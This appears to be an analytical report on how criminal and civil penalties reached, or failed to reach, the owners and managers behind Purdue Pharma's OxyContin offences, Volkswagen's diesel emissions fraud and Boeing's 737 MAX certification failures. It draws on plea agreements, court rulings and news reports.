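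The company and the three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million. Most of the company's $600 million was forfeited proceeds ($276.1 million), payments to government health programmes ($160 million) and money for private claims ($130 million). The criminal fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum. Michael Friedman, the president, paid $19 million, Howard Udell, the chief legal officer, $8 million, and Paul Goldenheim, the former medical head, $7.5 million. Each also paid a $5,000 fine.

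Pharmaceutical Executive's *Purdue Feels the Pain of OxyContin Felony, Fine* (2007) described the executives as "opening their own wallets". This shows that they owed the money themselves, but not whether the company or its owners later compensated them. The company's share of the penalties reduced what the Sackler family, whose trusts owned Purdue, could take out of the business.

Purdue Frederick, an associated business, pleaded guilty instead of Purdue Pharma. When a reporter asked why, a spokesman stopped replying, according to Common Dreams' *Big Pharma Commits Crime, Doesn't Do Time* (2007). The likely reason is that the government can exclude a convicted drug maker from federal health programmes, which accounted for over 30% of OxyContin revenue in 2012. In its 2020 plea agreement, Purdue Pharma kept the right to withdraw its plea if the health department moved to exclude the company's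 successor.

### Guilt without knowledge

None of the three men admitted knowing about the false claims. Prosecutors relied on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to food and drug offences in *United States v. Park* (1975). Quimbee's *Friedman v. Sebelius* explains that the doctrine makes an executive guilty of a misdemeanour if the company broke the law and he had the responsibility and authority to stop it. According to Midpage's *Friedman v. Sebelius*, the men accepted that they had this authority and had failed to use it for five and a half years.

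The doctrine addresses Coffee's worry about senior managers who avoid asking questions. If ignorance is no defence, an executive is safer finding out. But the doctrine tends to produce light sentences. Each man faced up to a year in prison, but the plea deals ruled that out. Judge James Jones called this "a close one" in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, but decided that prison was not appropriate when prosecutors had not proved that the men knew of the wrongdoing. Prosecutors had assured him that convictions without such proof would strongly deter the drug industry.

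The health department also barred the men from federal health programmes, at first for 20 years and later for 12. Such a ban shuts a drug executive out of much of the industry. In 2012 an appeals court upheld the department's power to exclude them but ruled that the choice of 12 years was arbitrary (Fleder, 2012, *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*). Goldenheim's lawyers had argued in their *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim* that the conviction alone punished him "harshly and permanently". This is plausible for a senior doctor, so the three men's punishment went beyond the money they had to pay.

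### What Purdue admitted in 2020

From 2002 Purdue required its sales representatives to report doctors who might be supplying abusers. Warning signs included long queues, very short appointments and patients who had travelled far. Senior employees reviewed the reports and placed some doctors on Region Zero, a list of doctors whom representatives should stop visiting.

In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), Purdue admitted that it conspired to defraud the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the agency that controls the supply of opioids, from about May 2007 to March 2017. Purdue had enough information about more than 100 prescribers to report them or stop visiting them, but failed to do so. It also sent the DEA sales data to support its requests for manufacturing quotas, without disclosing that Region Zero doctors had written over 1.4 million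 of the OxyContin prescriptions.

The other two felonies were conspiracies to pay kickbacks. Purdue paid two doctors speaking and consulting fees, partly to get them to prescribe more of its opioids. It also paid Practice Fusion, a medical records company, $959,700 for a package that included on-screen alerts prompting doctors to assess and treat pain. Purdue's marketing staff had estimated how much the package would increase sales.

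The offences Purdue admitted in 2020 differ from those of 2007. They did not include making the old claims about addiction again, so the first case may have ended that practice. The 2007 settlement set aside $4.6 million for monitoring under an agreement with the health department, but the monitoring evidently did not prevent the new offences.

### Who wanted the sales

The plea agreement does not identify which directors or executives were responsible. It mentions senior employees who reviewed the suspect doctors and a marketing manager who proposed the software alerts. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* of October 2020 gives the government's account of the Sacklers' role. Under it, four family members and the estate of a fifth agreed to pay $225 million to settle civil claims. The agreement quotes many of their emails, but they denied the allegations, which no court has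 tested.

The Sacklers owned Purdue through trusts and held seats on its board, unlike the scattered shareholders of the public companies in Coffee's account, who barely notice a fine. In 2017 a senior executive called the board the "de-facto" chief executive. In January 2010 management proposed a budget based on 3% growth in OxyContin prescriptions. Richard Sackler thought this was too low and took the matter to the board, where Mortimer D.A. Sackler wanted to push for a higher target.

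In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and sales fell. By June 2011 the company had cut its sales forecast from $3.9 billion to $2.8 billion. A company study sent to the board that October found that OxyContin prescriptions from Region Zero doctors had dropped by 86%. Many of the lost sales had evidently been to people who crushed the tablets to snort or inject them. According to the Department of Justice, the Sackler family asked managers to win the sales back rather than plan for a smaller market. In July 2012 Mortimer D.A. Sackler proposed looking for a new chief executive and considering a new head of sales.

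In 2013 Purdue hired consultants to find ways to raise OxyContin revenue. The settlement does not name them, but The Irish Times' *Former McKinsey partner jailed for deleting emails on US opioid work* (2025) identifies McKinsey as the firm that advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" sales. The consultants proposed concentrating sales visits on the heaviest prescribers, who wrote 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as other doctors. Visits raised prescriptions by 53% among these doctors, compared with 33% in the middle group. That August the consultants presented the plan to family members without Purdue's executives present, and one consultant wrote afterwards that the family had given a "ringing endorsement". Purdue then told sales representatives to visit top prescribers at least 24 times a year.

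The settlement's account of one doctor shows how Purdue's safeguards worked in practice. A pharmacy manager told a Purdue representative that the doctor was known as the "Candyman" because she put every patient on the highest dose she could. Purdue stopped visiting her in August 2010 but resumed 14 months later. Its representatives visited her at least 290 times between 2010 and 2018.

McKinsey agreed in 2024 to pay $650 million over its work for opioid makers. It was the first management consulting firm to face criminal responsibility for advice that led a client to commit a crime, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey*. Prosecutors also charged Martin Elling, a former senior partner, who admitted erasing more than 100 files after they began investigating Purdue. In May 2025 he received six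 months in prison, a $40,000 fine and 1,000 hours of community service, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Former Senior Partner at Global Management Firm Sentenced to Federal Prison*. The only prison sentence in these federal cases went to an outside consultant, for destroying records rather than for his advice.

### The money that left the company

Paul, Weiss (2021), a law firm for one side of the Sackler family, sent Congress the consultancy AlixPartners' analysis of Purdue's payments to its owners. Purdue was a partnership, so its owners owed the tax on its profits, and a large part of the payments went to tax authorities. The last column is the amount left after tax, which includes about $1.5 billion for other drug businesses that the family's trusts owned.

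| Year | Total paid out ($ million) | For tax ($ million) | Everything else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,368 | 540 | 828 |
| 2009 | 1,721 | 711 | 1,011 |
| 2010 | 1,626 | 654 | 972 |
| 2011 | 1,223 | 556 | 667 |
| 2012 | 1,021 | 460 | 562 |
| 2013 | 934 | 401 | 533 |
| 2014 | 795 | 436 | 360 |
| 2015 | 792 | 366 | 426 |
| 2016 | 651 | 249 | 401 |
| 2017 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| Total | 10,318 | 4,559 | 5,759 |

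Excluding tax, the owners took more money out of Purdue in 2008 alone than the company had agreed to pay in 2007. The three executives' combined penalty of $34.5 million equalled about 15 days of withdrawals at the 2008 rate. Over the decade, the owners took out nearly ten times the company's 2007 payment and about 26 times the $225 million that family members agreed to pay in 2020.

The Sacklers withdrew much less from Purdue before the first guilty plea, though sources disagree on the amount. The Department of Justice gives $126 million for 1997 to 2007, while DW's *Sackler family gets huge payout from Purdue Pharma* cites AlixPartners for $1.3 billion between 1995 and 2007. By either figure, average yearly withdrawals rose several times over after the plea.

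Sackler family emails in the settlement suggest that one reason was the owners' wish to take cash out of the company before lawsuits reached them. A week after the 2007 plea, Jonathan Sackler recalled an investment banker's advice that a family that is already rich should above all avoid becoming poor. David Sackler replied, "We're rich? For how long? Until which suits get through to the family?" In 2008 Richard Sackler wrote that the owners' surest way to spread their risk was to distribute more cash. The Department of Justice alleges that the family made some transfers from the company to keep money from future creditors.

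The family's lawyers dispute this. Paul, Weiss told Congress that most of the trusts dated from well before 2008 and served ordinary estate planning, but their age does not explain why so much money went into them after 2007. Monaghan (2021), writing for the other side of the family in *Questions for the Record*, rejected the claim that the Sacklers had withdrawn $10 billion for their own benefit and put the cash that reached their trusts at $4.12 billion. Excluding tax is reasonable, since the family could not keep that money, but the investments in other businesses still belonged to the family's trusts.

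Purdue's history suggests that owners can create Coffee's deterrence trap themselves, by taking out the money that would have paid the fine.

### Bankruptcy as a way out of the lawsuits

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while a court approves a plan to divide its assets among creditors. In return, the company is freed from its old debts. The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy, but they offered to pay into Purdue's plan if it also ended the opioid lawsuits against them, including lawsuits by victims who had not agreed to this.

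The Sackler family first offered about $4.3 billion, according to Midpage's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*. The family raised its offer to about $6 billion after several states objected. Over 95% of the creditors who voted supported the bankruptcy plan, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Non-Consensual Third-Party Releases in Chapter 11 Plans*. But fewer than 20% of creditors returned ballots, and thousands of victims voted against the plan, according to Justia's *Sackler Family's Controversial Opioid Deal Cannot Stand, Says Supreme Court*.

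A practical argument for the deal was that victims who sued separately might have spent years trying to reach the large share of the family's wealth that was in trusts. Monaghan listed 77 trusts for her clients' side of the family alone, nearly two thirds of them run from abroad. The eight former directors and estates on the two sides reported combined personal assets of about $1.1 billion, much less than the offer.

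In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that bankruptcy law does not allow a court to give people who are not bankrupt this kind of protection without the consent of those with claims against them. O'Melveny's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P. and the Future of Nonconsensual Third-Party Releases* (2024) points out that the Court did not decide what counts as consent.

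A new $7.4 billion settlement followed, which could free the Sacklers only from the claims of creditors who agreed to it. Under terms that state attorneys general announced in January 2025, the family pays up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue pays about $900 million. The family's share is more than the $5.8 billion, excluding tax, that its members and their businesses received in the decade after the first plea. But the family has had years to invest that money and has 15 more years to pay the settlement. Family members have said they acted "ethically and lawfully", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma to plead guilty to 3 criminal charges* (2020).

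### A $5.5 billion sentence

The court did not sentence Purdue for its 2020 plea until 28 April 2026. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo heard nearly seven hours of testimony from victims and others before imposing the sentence, according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026). The federal government will collect very little of what Purdue owes it.

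| Part of the 2020 deal | Amount | What the federal government can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $3.544 billion | Less than $36 million, if it recovers under 1 cent on the dollar |
| Criminal forfeiture | $2 billion | $225 million in cash, with up to $1.775 billion credited for what Purdue's plan gives states, tribes and local governments |
| Civil settlement | $2.8 billion | Less than $28 million, on the same assumption |

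The estimate of under 1 cent comes from ProgramBusiness' *Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Felonies Over OxyContin Sales* (2020), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The government agreed to treat the fine and the civil claim as ordinary unsecured debts, which have no collateral behind them. On that estimate, it will collect under 4% of the $8.3 billion. The government had good reason to accept this, since collecting more would have left less for victims and local governments, but the headline figure greatly overstates the punishment anyone will bear.

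Arleo called the deal "the best choice that I have", according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026), and told the victims that their government had failed them. The bankruptcy plan took effect on 1 May. Purdue closed, and a company with a public purpose took over its business. The 2020 agreements left prosecutors free to charge individuals, but they had charged none of Purdue's owners or executives when they announced the agreements.

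### Too small, or on the wrong people?

One explanation for Purdue's later offences is that the 2007 penalties were too small. The company's $600 million penalty was about a fifth of the $2.8 billion in sales it made while misleading doctors. Some of those sales would have happened anyway, so the penalty may have taken more than a fifth of what Purdue gained by lying. But Purdue could clearly have paid several times as much, because the money its owners withdrew over the next few years was still in the company in 2007.

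The size of the fine alone does not explain why Purdue offended again. David Sackler's email shows that at least one future director already feared lawsuits that would reach the family. The theory in the first section predicts that owners who expect heavy losses will make their company more careful. But if the Department of Justice is right, these owners moved their money out of reach and pressed for more sales. The threat of a larger future fine might only have made them withdraw the money faster.

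The other explanation is that the penalties fell on the wrong people. Purdue's chief executives after 2007 knew they could lose their careers over offences they had not known about, but they also worked for owners who talked of replacing the chief executive when sales fell. Coffee's warning about punishing only a replaceable manager fits Purdue closely, because the convictions removed three executives while several Sacklers stayed on the board for another 11 years.

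This explanation fits the evidence better, although it depends partly on allegations that the Sackler family denies. Purdue employees also decided which suspect doctors to keep visiting, and no Sackler sat on the review team. The case also doesn't show that personal punishment fails in general, because none of the three executives went to prison and no court punished the people who had the most power over the company and the most to gain from its sales.

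Purdue's representatives did not stop promoting opioids until February 2018, and the last Sackler stayed on the board until January 2019. Both changes came before the company's second guilty plea in 2020, so the penalties in that case cannot have caused them, but the investigation and the growing number of lawsuits may have.

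## Which Volkswagen managers were punished for the diesel fraud, and how late?

Courts have sentenced four people to prison over Volkswagen (VW) diesel cars rigged to cheat on emissions tests, two in the United States in 2017 and two in Germany in 2025. The German verdicts are still under appeal, eleven years after the fraud came to light, and no court has reached a verdict on VW's chief executive at the time. At BP and Purdue Pharma, nobody went to prison for the conduct behind the companies' guilty pleas.

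### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The United States phased in much stricter limits on these gases from 2004, with full effect from the 2007 model year. Before selling a new model, a manufacturer had to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model passed a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds.

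Because the pattern was public, engineers could write software to recognise it. VW admitted how the software worked in the statement of facts attached to its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice, signed in January 2017. During a test, the software, which US law calls a defeat device, ran the engine in a mode that met the limit. On the road it switched to a mode with much weaker emissions controls, and the car sometimes gave off 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed.

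In 2012 hardware began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software check the steering wheel's angle, because nobody steers a car on test rollers. VW installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told their owners it was an improvement.

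VW's subsidiary Audi developed a larger engine with its own defeat device. The engine used a urea solution, sprayed into the exhaust, to remove nitrogen oxides, and Audi's software cut the dose on the road. The car could then go longer between services and have a smaller tank for the solution, which left more boot space.

VW's engineers had commercial reasons to cheat. In 2006 they were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where selling diesels was an important goal for VW. They realised they could not build one that met the new emissions limit and also attracted enough buyers, so without cheating the company would have had to sell a less attractive car or none.

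VW's managers also had good reason to know that cheating was illegal. In 1974 VW paid $120,000 to settle an EPA complaint about switches that turned off emissions controls at certain temperatures. In 1998 seven makers of diesel truck engines paid $83.4 million in civil penalties over software that passed the laboratory test but let emissions rise on the motorway to save fuel. In May 2006 a VW engineer warned colleagues that a function they had borrowed from Audi was "pure" test-cheating and could "absolutely not be used" in the American engine. The earlier penalties did not deter VW's managers. Because the 1974 settlement was civil, VW's 2017 plea deal could still list a clean criminal record in the company's favour.

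### Who approved the device and who hid it

VW engineers raised objections in 2006, 2007 and 2013, and each time a more senior manager let the work go ahead. The statement of facts identifies these managers only by letters and describes them as senior employees below VW's management board.

In November 2006 staff briefed Supervisor B, who was in charge of engine development for the VW brand. He decided to keep the device and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor, Supervisor C, let the project continue after a contentious meeting in October 2007, although he knew the engine could pass only by cheating. In July 2012 engineers explained the software to Supervisor A and to a quality manager, Supervisor E. Both told them to destroy the document they had used. Supervisor A approved the steering-wheel check in April 2013.

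VW's managers heard the objection, understood it and went ahead, so a better system for reporting problems to them would have changed nothing. At the Macondo well, by contrast, BP's staff may not have seen the danger in skipping a check.

In March 2014 VW staff learned that two VW diesels had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount in road tests by West Virginia University. California regulators began asking questions. In April a task force showed Supervisor E what VW might have to pay for each car if regulators discovered the device. He and other supervisors decided to hide it while appearing to cooperate, and for over a year VW gave regulators false explanations and supposed fixes.

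At this stage the threat of a large fine probably encouraged the lying. The cars were already on the road, and confessing would have brought the penalty at once, while hiding the fraud might have avoided it. Leniency for companies that report themselves is meant to solve this problem, but at Volkswagen the people who would have had to report the fraud had also approved it.

On 19 August 2015 a VW employee ignored a script that supervisors had approved and told California's regulators that some cars treated emissions differently in tests than on the road. VW admitted to the defeat device two weeks later, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September. Some employees destroyed documents, though VW later recovered many of them. In November VW still denied that the larger engines contained forbidden software, but 17 days later Audi conceded that they did.

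### What the company paid

VW puts the total cost of the scandal so far at about €33 billion, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). More than $20 billion of that went to penalties and compensation in the United States. The largest part was the more than $9.5 billion that VW and its subsidiary Porsche repaid to American car buyers, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to the court that supervised the repayments. VW also paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties in the United States. German authorities imposed fines of more than a billion euros.

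The criminal fine could have been far larger. Prosecutors halved the financial loss VW had caused, to allow for the uncertainty of a contested hearing, which gave $8.5 billion. Under the sentencing guidelines, they then multiplied this by two to four, for a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. The multiplier was this high partly because senior staff had taken part in the fraud or deliberately ignored it, and partly because employees had obstructed the investigation. Prosecutors took about 20% off the lower figure for cooperation and subtracted the $11 billion VW had already agreed to spend on compensating customers and reducing pollution. VW also promised not to seek reimbursement for the fine or claim a tax deduction for it.

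By the time of the plea, VW had dismissed six people who took part in the fraud or failed to supervise those who did. It had suspended eight others and disciplined three more. Supervisor D, who had helped approve the script for misleading California, still ran engine development for the VW brand, according to the statement of facts.

### The people who faced criminal charges

| Person | Position | Charge | Outcome | Years from act to sentence |
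|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Diesel engineer | Conspiracy, for helping to create the device from 2006 | Pleaded guilty; 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine (2017) | 11 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of VW's environmental office in Michigan until early 2015 | Conspiracy and a Clean Air Act offence, for misleading regulators in 2015 | Pleaded guilty; 7 years in prison and a $400,000 fine (2017) | 2 |
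| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi and member of VW's management board | Fraud, for letting Audi go on selling suspect cars from 2016 | Confessed in Munich; 1 year 9 months, suspended, and a €1.1 million payment (2023) | 5 to 7 |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development, 2007 to 2011 | Fraud | 4 years 6 months in prison (2025, not final) | 14 to 18 |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Fraud | 2 years 7 months in prison (2025, not final) | Nearly 10 or more |
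| A former head of department | Middle manager | Fraud | 1 year 10 months, suspended (2025, not final) | Nearly 10 or more |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development for the VW brand | Fraud | 1 year 3 months, suspended (2025, not final) | Nearly 10 or more |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of VW until September 2015 | Fraud and market manipulation | Denies responsibility; trial halted because of ill health | No sentence |

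The last five cases are from the regional court in Braunschweig, near VW's headquarters. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) identifies Hadler and Jelden, and The Guardian's *Four former Volkswagen managers convicted of fraud in ‘dieselgate’ trial* (2025) identifies Neusser. Supervisor C appears to be Hadler and Supervisor A appears to be Neusser, based on their posts and dates. VW's admissions to American prosecutors do not bind either man.

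Only Liang and Schmidt have served prison sentences, although Stadler spent about four months in custody in 2018. The American authorities could arrest both men because Liang had moved to California to work for VW and Schmidt was passing through Miami airport on his way back from a holiday. Schmidt was one of six executives and employees whose indictment the US Department of Justice announced along with the company's plea in *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. American prosecutors also charged Winterkorn in 2018. But Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so managers who stayed in Germany could be tried only in German courts.

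Those courts have been slow. The first Braunschweig trial opened in September 2021, six years after the scandal broke, and took 175 days of hearings. Hadler was 59 when the court sentenced him, 14 years after he left the job. He and Jelden do not have to start their sentences until the appeal is over. Coffee's manager, with a target due this quarter, has little reason to worry about a sentence that far off.

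Neusser, the most senior of the four, received the shortest sentence. The former head of department got seven months more, although *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* describes him as the first VW employee to admit the fraud to American authorities. His admission may have helped keep him out of prison.

Winterkorn resigned within days of the scandal breaking. His trial began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident. The court has since suspended it because he is unfit to stand trial. Nobody knows whether it will resume, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's November 2026 report, *VW-Dieselskandal*.

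Another trial began in November 2025, one more in April 2026, and two in November 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that the last of them opened on 24 November with six defendants, and that the court has set more than 150 hearing dates up to December 2028. A verdict in December 2028 would come 13 years after the fraud became public.

Some of the accused will never have a public trial. In one of the new cases, prosecutors dropped proceedings against eight of eleven people in return for payments. One of the eight, a former head of VW's American business, reportedly paid €48,500, a very small sum for a senior executive. German law allows such deals without a finding of guilt, and they save years of hearings.

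### Were the convicted managers scapegoats?

All four convicted managers called themselves scapegoats for failures higher up. The engineers told the court that their superiors had imposed the cheating on them despite their objections, according to heise's *Former VW managers sentenced to prison and suspended sentences*. VW's leaders replied that they had only told the engineers to solve the problems and had never insisted that they do so illegally, and Winterkorn called himself an innocent victim of his employees.

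The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, agreed with part of the complaint. He said the four were not solely responsible, because many people had shared the work of developing the engines in a very hierarchical system. Others had played key roles, and prosecutors had not charged all of them. Schütz added that his court would probably not have dropped some of the cases that ended in payments. He also accused witnesses of deliberately giving false or vague evidence, some because they had been involved themselves.

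The court still found each of the four guilty of fraud from the moment he learned of the software. It gave Hadler, whom it placed "at the centre of events", a longer sentence than prosecutors had asked for. The total damage was about €2.1 billion, though the court did not hold all four equally responsible for it.

The American evidence also supports only half of the scapegoat argument. Junior engineers objected and their managers overruled them, but a head of engine development who lets a project continue knowing that it depends on cheating is one of the superiors the engineers were complaining about. No one has yet proved that anyone on the main board ordered or knowingly tolerated the fraud before 2015. The charges against Winterkorn might have settled the question, but they may never produce a verdict.

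### What the executives and their insurers paid

VW also had civil claims against its former leaders. In 2021 its supervisory board, which oversees the management board, concluded that Winterkorn had breached his duties by failing to investigate promptly and fully from late July 2015. Such neglect is much easier to prove than fraud. VW settled with Winterkorn, Stadler and the insurers that covered its directors and officers.

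| Who paid under the 2021 settlement | Amount | Share of VW's €33 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Winterkorn | €11.2 million | 0.03% |
| Rupert Stadler | €4.1 million | 0.01% |
| Insurers | €270 million | 0.8% |
| Total | €285.3 million | 0.9% |

The insurers provided almost 95% of this money, and VW's shareholders bore nearly all of the remaining loss. No individual could have repaid more than a small percentage of the €33 billion, so a better test is how much of his own wealth each man gave up. VW's shareholders could not find that out.

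German law required VW's shareholders to approve the settlements, which they did in July 2021. Minority shareholders sued, supported by the investors' association SdK, and in September 2025 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled largely in their favour. It struck down the approval of the insurers' deal because VW had not told shareholders that the deal also freed most other executives from liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). The approval of the deals with Winterkorn and Stadler may also be void because VW had not let shareholders ask about the two men's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). The judges sent that question back to the appeals court in Celle (law firm Oppenhoff, 2025).

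VW said it still wanted the same outcome. In 2026 it asked shareholders to approve a revised insurance deal, under which the insurers would pay about €278 million, and to confirm the settlement with Winterkorn. The shareholders approved both, and SdK is challenging both votes. Five years after the original settlement, Winterkorn's €11.2 million may still not be the final amount.

### The monitor, and whether engineering changed

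VW's plea deal required an outside monitor for up to three years. Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, took the job in 2017. In October 2019 he and the Department of Justice gave VW 90 more days to test its new measures, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. In September 2020 he announced that the company had met its commitments under the plea. When the monitoring ended, Volkswagen said he had found no new violations of the related settlements in his last audit report, from June 2020.

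VW made a member of its management board responsible for legal affairs and compliance, reorganised its whistleblower system, and reformed how it developed engines, with audits to check the reforms. It also adopted a single code of conduct for the whole group (Associated Press, 2020). A whistleblower system could have helped the engineers who objected in 2006, provided that their complaint reached someone above the managers who had approved the device. Thompson's remit did not include Porsche, according to an announcement by his deputy's law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, although some Porsche cars had carried Audi's defeat device.

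VW stopped selling diesel cars in the United States after the scandal, so its engineers no longer had to reconcile the American emissions limit with what American customers wanted. That makes it hard to tell how the new rules would have worked under the pressure of 2006. More than 86% of the owners who completed the FTC's claims process also gave up their cars instead of having them modified.

In Europe, VW kept selling diesels and updated the software in millions of existing cars. The update fully reduced nitrogen oxides only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and much of Europe is colder than that for a large part of the year. VW argued that this protected the engine, and the German vehicle authority had approved the update. In July 2022 the European Union's highest court ruled that such software is a defeat device, and that a manufacturer cannot justify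 it if it reduces emissions controls for most of the year. VW's first engineering response to the scandal, when it already faced the prospect of billions in penalties, was therefore software that again cleaned the exhaust less in ordinary driving than in a test. VW began installing the update before Thompson arrived, so the ruling is not evidence that his work failed.

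## Did the 737 MAX settlements reach anyone who decided on the aircraft?

The only person American prosecutors have charged over the 737 MAX is Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot who dealt with regulators about pilot training. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Nobody has faced charges over the design of the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing itself has agreed to pay or spend about $3.7 billion in two deals with the Department of Justice.

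### What the software did

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's, and their size and position made the nose pitch up in tight turns at high speed. Airline pilots don't make such turns with passengers on board, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a new model to handle them properly before approving it. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

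At first MCAS could act only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing, to meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall.

The 737 MAX has two sensors on its fuselage that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but MCAS read only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before, but an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. In March 2019, MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed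 with 157 people on board. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months.

### Why MCAS used one sensor and pilots didn't know about it

In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as dangerous enough to need a second sensor, although the version on its tanker for the US Air Force uses two. Boeing expected pilots to deal with the problem, and the FAA assumes in its guidance that they respond within four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, found this test result in at least six internal Boeing documents, but found no evidence that Boeing had shown it to the FAA, its customers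 or their pilots.

Some engineers saw the danger. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". After a test flight in June 2016 the same engineer raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings, but colleagues dismissed them. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered the possibility and decided that crews could manage with familiar techniques. This is a poor defence because Boeing had kept MCAS out of the crews' manuals.

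Boeing left it out mainly for commercial reasons. The FAA decides how much extra training pilots need to move to a new version of an aircraft. "Level B" training is a computer course of a few hours, and "Level D" requires a session in a full flight simulator, which costs airlines much more. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this one customer. The chief project engineer told the committee that Level B was a "design objective".

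In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". That year managers also rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training.

The training goal explains Boeing's silence better than it explains the decision to use a single sensor, which was based on the hazard assessment. But the silence and the sensor decision are connected, because reopening the assessment would have drawn attention to a system that Boeing wanted regulators to see as routine.

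### Who made the choices

Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the extension of MCAS in March 2016. Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he did not know at the time that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken over ten seconds to respond to it. He had relied on engineers over whom he had no direct authority, and said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Senior managers on the programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

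Hours after the two men approved the extension, Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the extension, and Forkner may not have known about it either. The committee could not tell whether the approval and Forkner's request were coordinated.

Forkner learned in November 2016 that MCAS could activate at low speed, when it did so while he was flying a simulator. He wrote to a fellow technical pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. A week later Forkner proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft report on training, and neither man told the FAA's training group what they had learned. The group settled on Level B training in July 2017.

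These messages come from a statement of facts that Boeing accepts as true, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). They also show the pressure on Forkner, who had written in 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". Like Coffee's middle manager, he had a target to meet and expected to suffer personally if he missed it.

### The 2021 agreement

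In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and deferred the case for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, most of it in compensation. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion, including anything Boeing had already paid them for the grounding, and the victims' families were to receive $500 million. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

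That penalty equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. By Coffee's arithmetic, a fine no larger than the gain is too small to deter on its own. Boeing had other losses, but they came from the crashes.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the misconduct was not widespread, did not involve many employees and was not "facilitated by senior management". Prosecutors gave this as one reason why Boeing needed no outside monitor. Yet they added points when calculating the fine because someone with "substantial authority" had taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. Both statements can be true because the sentencing guidelines use that term for people well below the top of a company. The agreement does not identify the person.

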